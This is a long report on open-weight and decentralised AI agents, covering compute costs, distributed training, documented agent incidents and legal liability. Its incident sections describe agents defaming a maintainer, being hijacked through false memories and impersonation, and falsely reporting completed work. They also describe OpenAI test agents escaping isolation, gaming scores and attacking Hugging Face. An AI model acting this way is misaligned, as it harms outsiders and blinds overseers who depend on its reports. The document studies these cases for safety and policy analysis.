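Not every operator can run a model whose weights are public. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Compressed to 4 bits each, they would occupy 1.5 terabytes, so an operator would need at least 19 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. Most operators would have to rent these processors or pay a company that hosts the model.

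Smaller models take longer to catch up. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best model for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the overall leader in September, and the best for a single server scored 10 points below.

Going by these figures, if a company releases a closed model with a new ability in January, an operator who can afford to rent a cluster of processors can probably get a model with a similar ability and no safeguards sometime between roughly March and August. An operator with one consumer graphics card may have to wait until about the end of the year. Companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the ability may exist well before January.

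Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could already turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 per release.

### Training a model across many owners

Every model in these comparisons comes from an identifiable company, so a regulator could at least ask Moonshot or Amazon to test a model before releasing it. If training were spread over many owners, there might be no single company to ask.

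The main obstacle is again the slow connection between distant machines. The 72 billion weights of a model such as Covenant-72B take up 144 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Sending them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 19 minutes, which is far too long to wait after every training step.

The usual solution is to exchange less data. Each participant trains its own copy of the model for many steps on different data. The participants then send one another compressed summaries of how their weights have changed, combine the summaries to update their copies, and begin another round. If anyone can join, the network also has to detect and discard useless or malicious contributions.

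Covenant-72B's operators trained it from scratch over the public internet without having to trust one another. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model from the company Prime Intellect, was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than training from scratch does, since each machine can work through its own attempts and send back only the results. But developers generally apply it to a model that already works, so INTELLECT-2 is weaker evidence that a group of strangers could build a model from scratch.

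These projects are small compared with the largest training runs. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each word fragment in the training data. Even if Covenant-72B had learned from 10 trillion fragments, its training would have taken 6 × 72 billion × 10 trillion calculations, or about 4.3 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a closed model from July 2025, is over a hundred times as much, at 5 × 10²⁶, though Epoch AI labels that figure speculative. Allen and colleagues found a lack of cost comparisons for running models, and such comparisons are also lacking for training.

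Hu and Rong warn that no single participant can halt a model that a group is training together, a risk that the researcher Long called the "No-Off Problem" in 2024. If one owner leaves because the model has developed a dangerous ability, the others can continue training it. Like infrastructural hardness, this concerns only what one party can do alone, and the training still stops if enough owners leave. Once the group has published the trained weights, the model is as hard to stop as any other open-weight model.

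For now, it is easier for an operator who wants a capable model without safeguards to modify one that a company has already paid to train than to train a new one.

### What openness makes possible

The same access lets outsiders study more than the answers they would get through an API. With the weights, researchers can trace what happens inside the model, alter it and see what changes, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the best of its time. AISI's own researchers use open weights for some of their work, and TamperBench required them.

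Open weights rarely come with the material used to produce them, so outsiders can study a model but often can't check what data it learned from. Mozilla checked sixteen notable releases and found that none provided the full account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Casper and colleagues add that some major developers of open-weight models don't consistently promise not to take legal action against people who test their safeguards in good faith.

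Operators also gain control over their own data and tools. A business can run a model without sending confidential documents to the developer, adapt the model to its work, and decide when to change it. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with little commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava diseases on a phone without a signal. However, in Mozilla's survey of developers, projects with open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than those with closed ones, and 27% of respondents named infrastructure costs as a challenge.

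Open models can be very cheap to run. One attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Defenders testing their own networks save as much as attackers do.

Whether open models help defenders more than attackers is disputed. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can prevent millions more. A defender who has to analyse malicious code may well prefer a model that doesn't refuse. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't change its defences that fast. One successful defence isn't enough to settle the question, and Papadatos's point about speed seems right for organisations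 with few technical staff. The lag between closed and open-weight models helps them a little, because defenders with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses several months before an equally capable open-weight model appears.

The last benefit is that no single supplier can withdraw the service. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights would let other organisations host the model. The operator of an agent that runs on a model with released weights can change hosts after a price rise, a bankruptcy or an account ban, even if the host had a good reason for the ban.

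## What harm have these agents done, and what do tests show?

The best-documented harms from agents on open platforms have been modest so far, and include a theft of about $100,000, a mistaken transfer of tokens worth $450,000 and an attack on one programmer's reputation. But in tests, strangers took control of such agents with little more than a well-chosen message. A much larger break-in, in July 2026, came from a closed model running on machines that its owner could switch off.

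These cases have different causes. An operator may intend the harm, an outsider may manipulate the agent, the agent may go wrong by itself, or several agents may lead one another to cause it.

### An agent attacks a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Users download it about 130 million times a month, according to Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). The maintainers accept AI-written code only if a human can show that they understand it.

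In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement, which Shambaugh rejected. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the post accused him of discrimination and hypocrisy, and that the agent later published an apology.

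The operator then came forward anonymously. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), in the AI Incident Database, gives Shambaugh's account of what the operator told him. The operator called the agent a social experiment in writing scientific software. They said they had given it its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies so that no company could see everything it did. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually told it to reply without asking first. They denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared.

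The agent's instruction file described it as a programming "God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right and not to be abusive. The file contained none of the usual tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the combative lines had appeared.

Shambaugh thinks it 75% likely that the agent wrote and published the post on its own, 20% likely that the operator directed it, and 5% likely that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. The agent had worked for 59 hours without a break and produced long posts faster than a person could, which supports the first explanation. But the operator is anonymous and supplied no activity logs, so their story could be false.

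The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack and never explained why. After Shambaugh asked them to shut it down, its account on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers work, became inactive. The operator could have stopped the agent at any time, so the case has an accountability gap but no incapacitation gap.

None of the cases in this section clearly involves an operator who set out to cause harm. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, reports meeting people, some with considerable resources, who intend to release groups of self-sovereign agents. Some see it as performance art, and others are convinced that software can't be dangerous. This is hearsay about plans, but it suggests that such a case may yet occur.

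### Stealing from an agent through its memory

An attacker stole about $100,000 in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, from AIXBT, the agent that posts trading suggestions. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) attributes the theft to command injection, meaning that the attacker got the agent to carry out the attacker's commands. The paper doesn't explain whether the attacker fooled the model or broke into the software that instructs it. Either way, nobody could reverse the payment.

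Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, tested whether an outsider could steal from an ElizaOS agent without breaking into any system. They gave an agent a wallet and an account on X, then asked it for money in a reply. The agent sent 0.001 ether, first on a test network and then with real funds. The researchers stopped this attack by marking everything from X as untrusted and telling the model not to follow instructions in it.

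The same defence failed to protect the agent's memory. An ElizaOS agent has a single memory for all its users and platforms. On the chat service Discord, the researchers sent a message that combined an invented record of earlier exchanges with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. A different user, whom the attacker had never contacted, later used X to ask the agent for an ordinary transfer. The agent sent the money, this time test currency, to the attacker's address.

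Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how well models resist false instructions during simulated blockchain tasks, such as transfers, trades and votes in a DAO. It has 135 tasks that take several steps, and 564 attacks on them. The researchers tested four closed models, putting the same false instructions either in data that the agent looked up or in its memory. Stronger models resisted both attacks better. The strongest almost never followed false instructions in the data, but followed those in its memory 55.1% of the time. The memory attack worked better even though the researchers had added persuasive wording only to the data version.

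This figure measures how often a model acts on a false memory that is already there, not how often an outsider could plant one. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better.

Retraining was the most effective defence. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on thousands of examples, some of which contained false memories. In a smaller test with one-step tasks, successful attacks fell from 103 out of 121 to two. Warnings in the prompt stopped only about 30% of attacks.

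Two successes in 121 may still be too many for an agent with a wallet, because a thief can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1.7% chance of success, a thief who tried 100 times would have an 82% chance of succeeding at least once.

Researchers disagree about whether the main defence should be in the model or in the system around it. Patlan and colleagues want models that handle money as carefully as a professional auditor would. Allen and colleagues argue that defences inside the model will be inadequate as agents gain more access, so the surrounding system must provide the protection. Pramod Viswanath of Princeton worked on both papers. For payments, the second approach seems safer, because a spending limit enforced by ordinary code still applies when a false memory has misled the model.

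### Twenty researchers try to break six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenClaw agents, each with a persistent memory, an email account, access to Discord and permission to run any program on its own virtual machine. The agents could also rewrite their own instructions. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

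The study describes eleven cases in detail. The table gives six in which somebody other than the operator exploited an agent.

| What the researcher did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claimed an urgent deadline and asked for a list of recent emails | The agent handed over 124 records, then the text of nine emails that had nothing to do with the researcher |
| Asked for a Social Security number, then for the whole email containing it | The agent refused the first request but sent the complete email, including bank and medical details |
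| Used the operator's name in a new private channel | The agent deleted its memory and settings files and gave the impostor administrative access |
| Got the agent to save a link to a shared rulebook, then changed the rules | The agent tried to make other agents shut down and removed people from the Discord server |
| Posed as the operator and reported a false emergency | The agent emailed a defamatory accusation to its entire contact list |
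| Sent about ten emails with large attachments | The operator's mail server stopped working |

The impersonation worked because the agent's caution didn't carry over between conversations. When the researcher changed their display name in an existing channel, the agent saw that the account number hadn't changed and refused. In a new channel, it had no record of its earlier suspicion and relied on the name. Storing the operator's account number in the agent's instructions would partly fix this on Discord, but other services may not offer such a reliable identifier.

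A researcher also exploited a mistake by an agent called Ash, which had named six people in a public post without asking them. The researcher, who was one of the six, complained and then rejected every remedy as insufficient. Ash deleted names from its memory, showed the researcher an internal document and finally agreed to leave the server. Its operator ended this with one message telling it to stay. The operators could intervene in every case if they noticed in time.

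The agents resisted some attacks. One refused to spread instructions hidden in encoded text or an image, and ignored more than 14 variations of fake administrator commands. But Shapira and colleagues warn against treating a failed attack as proof of safety. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the operator before one succeeded.

The study shows that these failures can happen but doesn't estimate how often. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and the agents had far broader permissions than a cautious operator would grant. Many of the worst failures involved agents on Kimi K2.5, but this doesn't show that Claude is safer, because the researchers didn't run the same attacks on both models.

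It is also better evidence that agents are easy to steer than that they act independently. People prompted most of what the agents did. OpenClaw can wake an agent at set times to work on its own, but this feature often failed. Even after a repair, the agents didn't use it to pursue goals unless somebody told them to.

### Mistakes without an attacker

An OpenClaw agent named Lobstar Wilde made the most expensive mistake. According to Marino and Juels, it was supposed to tip someone $100 in SOL but sent tokens worth $450,000. They also say the error pushed up the price of SOL by 32%, which is implausible for such a large currency. They may mean the price of the tokens the agent sent. The operator could not cancel the transfer and could recover the tokens only if the recipient returned them. The $450,000 is a paper value, and selling that many tokens at once could have brought in much less.

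Marino and Juels also mention an agent that Alibaba's researchers were developing. The researchers discovered that, without being told to, it had opened hidden network connections and was mining cryptocurrency, which means using computers to earn newly issued coins. We can learn little from this case about decentralised platforms because the company controlled the agent, but it is an example of an uninstructed agent seeking money.

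In Shapira and colleagues' study, some serious errors followed requests that involved no deception. One researcher emailed a secret to the agent Ash and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher pressed it and twice approved a drastic option, Ash wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still on the email provider's server, and the operator had to reinstall the software by hand.

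False reports like this one are especially risky when an agent works unsupervised, because its operator may rely on them to decide whether to step in. In another test, a researcher asked Ash to monitor a file. Ash started two programs that would run forever, reported that it had finished and left them running.

### Does cryptocurrency add new kinds of harm?

Marino and Juels argue that it does. They identify three routes to harm they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. Their paper reports no experiment, so the cases above are a useful check on its argument.

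Marino and Juels use "autonomy" to mean that nobody may be able to stop or undo what an agent does on a blockchain. The AIXBT theft and Lobstar Wilde's mistake support the point about undoing, since a bank might have reversed either payment. Neither case involved an agent that its operator couldn't stop. Marino and Juels also worry that an agent could publish a fraudulent smart contract, such as a pyramid scheme, that would keep attracting victims after somebody shut the agent down. None of these cases involved such a contract.

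Investigators may be unable to connect a blockchain address to an agent or its operator, or even to tell that an agent was involved. Researchers studying these agents' wallets already have this problem. Cryptocurrency makes it easier to move money anonymously, but an agent can do harm anonymously without it. MJ Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous using ordinary internet accounts.

Automaticity concerns an agent's ability to recruit help. A smart contract can pay whoever meets its conditions, so people may work for an agent even if they don't trust it or don't know that it is an agent. Marino and Juels imagine an agent that offers a bounty for a crime, though none of the cases here involves one. The escrow contracts on Virtuals use the same mechanism for lawful jobs, which suggests that such a bounty would work. The contract would also need reliable confirmation that somebody had done the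 job.

Fraud, theft and anonymous payment were common on blockchains long before agents arrived, but Marino and Juels argue that agents add to the danger because they can act on a larger scale, make their own errors and pursue goals that nobody gave them. They also concede that blockchains are less lawless than their argument might suggest. Exchanges often identify their customers, companies can freeze stablecoins, and Ethereum's users once reversed a theft by changing the record. The cases so far support only the conclusion that cryptocurrency makes ordinary failures of AI agents harder to undo.

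### Agents that influence one another

Agents can pass both useful and harmful practices to one another. In Shapira and colleagues' study, one Claude agent taught another how to download research papers, adjusting its advice when the first method failed. On another occasion, one warned the other that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two agreed on a safety policy. But Ash sent another agent the link to its compromised rulebook without being asked, which gave anyone who could edit the rulebook a way to influence both agents.

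A researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages, and they continued for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so the cost was small. Without being asked, they also designed a system for coordinating agents.

These were small groups in a laboratory. The most detailed record of a large group comes from OpenAI, and it involves a closed model.

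### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its unreleased models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must find a weakness in a program and use it to retrieve a hidden code. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how both restrictions failed.

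As early as May, during training, an agent left a note for other agents in a system that supplied software packages. Agents turned this system into a message board and found ways to reach the internet through it. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the system in early July without understanding what the agents had been using it for. The rebuild erased the board, but the agents had a new one by 8 July.

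Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later examined the agents' records. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that they identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. They did not need to do this, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the codes.

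On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face that people had accidentally exposed online. The next day agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on the company's servers, then spread to several groups of machines. They divided up the work among themselves. One agent hesitated because it lacked permission to attack a real company, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

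Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the intruders reached some internal datasets and service credentials. The company found no sign that they had altered the public models on its site. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. It first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing the attackers' commands, so it ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers.

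At that point, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew who was responsible, or whether the attackers were using a closed or an open-weight model. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the next day its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the weights of the model that had led the attack.

Ball calls these agents rogue but not sovereign. They acted against their owner's wishes, but their weights never left OpenAI's computers, and they didn't try to copy themselves or find other machines. Somebody could have cut the power as a last resort, but that was of little use before 19 July because whoever controlled it didn't know they needed to. By then, the agents had been running commands on Hugging Face's servers for up to eight days.

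If an anonymous operator had run the same attack with an open-weight model on rented machines, Hugging Face could still have removed the intruders from its own servers. But no company would have recognised its agents in the evidence, come forward and turned them off. An operator who had also given up control of the agents could not have turned them off even after coming forward.

The incident also offers some support for Hu and Rong's view that the harness strongly affects an agent's behaviour. OpenAI had tested the models without the protections it uses for customers. It later found that ChatGPT's instructions and harness could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, though the figure is OpenAI's own.

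OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. If that lag holds, they would reach this level between November 2026 and February 2027. It could take longer, because the lag is measured against released models and OpenAI never released this one.

### Risks from many agents at once

Some risks arise only when many agents are active, even if each one seems harmless by itself. The evidence for them is uneven.

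Agents built on the same model could fail together, though this is mostly an inference. If thousands of operators run the same weights, a message that fools one copy may well fool the others. However, copies of a model don't always behave alike. At OpenAI, where one model drove most of the attack, about 500 of the 1,200 agents on the message board didn't join in.

Agents that share a hosting service can also fail together. When an agent tested by Shapira and colleagues tried to write about Hong Kong politics, the service running its model, Kimi K2.5, repeatedly cut off its answers with an "unknown error". Any other agent using that service could have hit the same error, even though the model's weights were open.

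Researchers have observed collusion only among agents running on one company's systems. OpenAI's agents cooperated unprompted and against their instructions. Their shared systems made it easier for them to find one another, and their similar tasks gave them a common aim. Ball predicts that future groups will combine models from different developers and spread across dozens of cloud companies.

There is stronger evidence that nobody may be able to see what a group of agents is doing. An OpenAI team noticed the message board in late May, but the people who handled the security incident in July didn't know about it. This happened inside a single company with access to all the records. On open platforms, the information is scattered from the start. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, deliberately divided the agent's work among several model companies.

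Even counting agents is difficult. Moltbook, a social network meant only for AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as agents produced 54% of the activity there.

METR and Redwood could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Nobody has a comparable collection of transcripts from agents that separate operators run on their own machines.

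## Who is legally responsible for what an agent does?

Existing law usually holds the operator responsible, who launched the agent and profits from it. But a victim may be unable to find the operator, or may win in court and then learn that the operator can't stop the agent. Hu and Rong argue that either problem makes ordinary regulation ineffective. Their main example, the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash, supports a narrower conclusion.

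### What a rule needs in order to work

Hu and Rong describe a rule as an authority telling somebody what to do, checking whether they did it and imposing a penalty if they didn't. Licences work this way as much as prison sentences do, since somebody has to apply for a licence. A law that requires privacy features in software also instructs a person to build them. Hu and Rong list four conditions that any such rule depends on, and argue that decentralised agents can break all of them.

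A legal instruction must have an identifiable recipient. An anonymous builder can copy a model, launch an agent through smart contracts and leave only a blockchain address. Courts have experimented with sending legal papers as NFTs to such addresses, but this doesn't identify who has to pay.

An authority must also be able to observe what an agent does. A secure enclave hides an agent's workings, which makes the agent much harder to inspect in advance. This secrecy matters much less after a fraud, because the victim has the agent's messages and the blockchain shows where the money went.

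Holding a person legally responsible requires an authority with power over them. Activity can move to a more permissive country, as Bitcoin mining did after China banned it in 2021, but people move less easily than software. Alexey Pertsev, a Russian co-founder of Tornado Cash, lived near Amsterdam, and a Dutch court tried him.

Finally, the person must be able to understand and follow the rule, and following it must change how the system behaves. Hu and Rong consider failure to meet this condition the most fundamental kind. A builder who has given away every means of control can't obey an order to stop the agent.

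An accountability gap arises when no maker or operator can be identified, and an incapacitation gap arises when a known person's compliance changes nothing. Neither is quite the same as the "responsibility gap" that the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004, which concerned learning machines whose makers could not have foreseen or controlled what the machines did.

Hu and Rong conclude that applying ordinary rules to decentralised AI is a "category error", and that the rules need to be part of the technology. They don't claim that such agents are ungovernable, but they mostly consider whether a rule can change an agent that is already running. A rule can also work earlier, by discouraging people from launching agents they won't be able to stop.

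### How responsibility spreads across suppliers

Hu and Rong also argue that responsibility disappears among an agent's suppliers, because each has a good reason not to answer for the agent. The owner of an undersea cable carries data without examining it, and an internet provider forwards encrypted messages that it can't read. The computers that maintain a blockchain are meant to process every valid transaction, whatever its purpose. The owner of a machine on a decentralised compute market rents out an enclave that the processor's manufacturer designed so that neither of them can see inside. The agent makes the decisions, but nobody can sue or fine it, because the law doesn't treat it as a person.

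This resembles what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to an outcome that none of them fully deserves the blame. Hu and Rong extend the idea from departments of an organisation to layers of technology.

Their list of suppliers leaves out the people with the most influence over the agent, namely the developers of the model and the harness and, above all, the operator who combined the two. The operator can't rely on a cable company's excuse, however good it is. The suppliers' excuses matter most when nobody can find the operator, and suppliers can no longer plead ignorance once they have been told what they are hosting.

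### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users deposit tokens into a shared pool from one address and later withdraw the same amount to another. Because many people use the same pool, outsiders struggle to match withdrawals to deposits. Pertsev, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov created the service in 2019, and in 2020 they gave up the power to change the smart contracts that run its main pools. Some people use mixers to keep their finances private, and thieves use them to launder money.

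*U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) announced sanctions on 8 August that barred Americans from using the service. It put the amount laundered through Tornado Cash at more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group. In *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, Levin, McDonald and colleagues count 37 smart contracts on the original sanctions list, at least 20 of which nobody could change.

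Six Tornado Cash users sued the US Treasury over its sanctions on the service. A district court sided with the Treasury, partly because the contracts earned revenue for the DAO that ran Tornado Cash, as BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* explains. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeal court, reversed the decision on 26 November 2024.

The sanctions law allows the government to block property in which foreigners have an interest. The appeal judges reasoned that property is something a person can own and keep others from using. A smart contract that nobody can change or remove isn't property in this sense, because nobody can stop others from using it. The Treasury's regulations also list contracts and services as property, but the judges found that the smart contract was neither. It had no second party who could agree to anything, as a contract requires, and it involved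 none of the human effort that a service does.

The district court had compared the smart contracts to a vending machine. The appeal judges answered that, unlike a vending machine, the contracts have no owner, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025). They also observed that the sanctions had not stopped the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money. Their ruling doesn't expressly extend to contracts that somebody can still change. The judges didn't decide whether Tornado Cash was an organisation that the Treasury could sanction, and they left Congress to fill any gap in the law.

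The Treasury did not appeal. On 21 March 2025 its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) lifted the sanctions on Tornado Cash, citing the "novel legal and policy issues" they raised (quoted in Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*). OFAC (2025) kept Semenov himself on the sanctions list, so Americans still could not deal with him.

The criminal cases concerned people rather than contracts. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Pertsev to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), the court's summary, traces $1.2 billion to 36 thefts and gives $2.2 billion as a broader estimate. The Treasury's much higher figure probably covers all money that passed through the mixer, lawful or not.

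Pertsev argued that users were responsible for preventing abuse and that he had no technical means of preventing it. The judges replied that Tornado Cash worked as its makers had designed it, and that if he had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built in a way to do so. They also stressed that he knew about the thefts and kept improving the service until August 2022.

Pertsev left detention in early 2025 to prepare his appeal. *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, the DeFi Education Fund's account of a 2026 panel, reports that the appeal court had not yet announced a date. The panel's moderator hoped for a hearing in 2027. The Fund campaigns on behalf of developers like Pertsev.

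In August 2025, a jury in New York convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors couldn't agree on two other charges, conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate sanctions. Storm then asked the judge to overturn the conviction. Prosecutors had also charged Semenov, but he was not in custody and did not stand trial.

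The contracts kept working, but people used them less. Hu and Rong cite a 2025 study by Cristodaro and colleagues, which found that transactions fell sharply after the sanctions because intermediaries complied. They add that a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reached the same conclusion.

Tornado Cash therefore has no accountability gap, because its founders are known, but it does have a clear incapacitation gap, because jailing one of them did not change the code. Hu and Rong correctly write that punishment and sanctions had no effect on the running program. However, the sanctions did lead fewer people to deposit money, and a mixer can launder only what people deposit.

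They also argue that all four traditional aims of punishment (retribution, deterrence, incapacitation and rehabilitation) fail for decentralised AI, and cite Tornado Cash to show that deterrence fails. But the threat of prison is meant to deter people, and the fact that a program keeps running is little evidence of whether the next builder will take the risk. A lawyer for Aztec Labs warned at the 2026 panel that ambiguous law would drive founders away from the Netherlands and the EU. The lawyer is an interested party, but if the prediction is right, the prosecution does influence other builders, although some of them will work elsewhere.

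The Dutch reasoning should worry anyone who plans to seal an agent. The judges treated the missing off switch as the builder's own choice, so it counted against Pertsev instead of excusing him. His appeal lawyer, Judith de Boer, asks whether someone should be responsible forever for what others do with code that nobody can change. Her objection is strongest for a builder who publishes a program and stops working on it. Pertsev kept developing the service while knowing about the thefts, so his conviction doesn't settle what should happen to such a builder.

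An AI agent is easier to stop than the mixer Tornado Cash, because the agent's model runs on particular machines that somebody can unplug. Tornado Cash's contracts run on all the computers that maintain Ethereum, and users pay for each transaction.

A mixer also does the same thing every time, and a user decides to launder money with it, whereas an agent might commit a fraud that neither its operator nor any user asked for. The operator can't then blame the users, as Pertsev did, but can more plausibly claim not to have known about the crime. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning probably wouldn't protect the agent's money, because whoever holds a wallet's private key can stop everyone else from using what's in it.

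### One fraud and several possible defendants

Suppose developer A releases an open-weight model. B retrains it to stop refusing harmful requests and publishes the new version. C writes an open-source harness. D combines the two into an agent that offers investors a return of 5% a week, and hundreds of people buy its token to fund it. The agent invents a record of successful trades. E sends it $20,000 in stablecoins, which the agent spends on computing and on payments to earlier investors.

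The EU's AI Act gives most duties to providers, who develop a model or system and release it or put it into use under their own name. It gives some duties to deployers, who use a system for more than personal purposes.

| Party | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A, the model's developer | Provider of a general-purpose model. If A publishes the weights under a free licence, A can skip some documentation but still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. A loses the exemption if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training calculations. |
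| B, who modified it | Usually not a provider of the model, because the retraining is too small |
| C, who wrote the harness | Largely exempt as the author of free open-source software, but could lose the exemption by charging for it |
| D, who launched the agent | Provider of the agent, and also its deployer if D runs it as a business |
| Token holders | No duties, unless they run the agent together |

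In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when somebody who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider. They usually become one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Training a model the size of Covenant-72B on 10 trillion word fragments would take about 4.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the threshold would be about 1.4 × 10²⁴.

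Removing the safeguards by retraining the model on 100 million tokens would take B about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ calculations. B would have to use about 33,000 times as much computing to count as a provider. The test measures how much computing a change takes, not how dangerous the change is, so it misses retraining that removes safeguards with little computing.

D has more legal responsibility. Under the Act, a provider must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, and releasing the system as open source doesn't remove this duty. The Act also bans systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, and this ban may cover a fraudulent agent. Investment advice isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the heavier duties for those uses probably wouldn't apply.

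Hu and Rong point out that even the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions assume an identifiable provider, and that the Act does not address pseudonymous developers or agents that support themselves. An anonymous developer would still be bound by the law, but a regulator would have nobody to fine for breaking it.

The AI Act also gives E no right to compensation. The EU's new product liability rules apply to software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, and a victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. But they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not money lost to fraud.

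That leaves E with general law. To win a negligence claim, E must show that a defendant owed E a duty of care and caused the loss by failing to take reasonable care. Courts in countries such as Britain and the United States are reluctant to find a duty when the loss is purely financial and the two sides never dealt with each other. This helps A and C, whose work came several steps before the fraud. B is easier to blame because B deliberately removed the refusals, but E would also have to show that the original model would have refused to deceive investors.

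D dealt with E through the agent. If D knew that the trading record was false, or didn't care whether it was true, E can sue for fraud. If D didn't know, E may still have a claim for careless misstatement. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was small and the decision doesn't bind other courts.

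Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim go ahead against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. The ruling was preliminary, but here too the claim was against the people behind the software, not the software itself.

American prosecutors might also charge D with unlicensed money transmission. Allen and colleagues explain that in 2013 the Treasury's financial crime agency, FinCEN, classed exchangers and administrators of virtual currency as money transmitters, but not ordinary users. D is a user if the agent trades only D's money, but may have to register and check customers' identities if the agent takes their money to exchange it or pass it on.

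C is safer because FinCEN's 2019 guidance distinguishes supplying anonymising software from providing an anonymising service. Storm's conviction makes that distinction less reassuring for programmers. He argued that he never controlled his users' money, but the judge had ruled before trial that the charge didn't require control.

### When token holders are liable

Token holders risk being treated as business partners, which many of them probably don't expect. Under American law, people who run a business together for profit can form a partnership without signing anything, and each partner can be liable for all its debts.

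Ooki DAO ran a trading platform that two founders had transferred to it from their company. One of them had told supporters that after the transfer the founders would be unable to comply if regulators asked them to. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator, sued the DAO in 2022 and argued that anyone who had voted with their tokens was a member. A federal court in California let the regulator deliver the legal papers through the DAO's chat box and online forum. In June 2023 the court ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and shut down its website. No member had appeared to defend the DAO, so the judgment is weak evidence of how a court would rule in a contested case.

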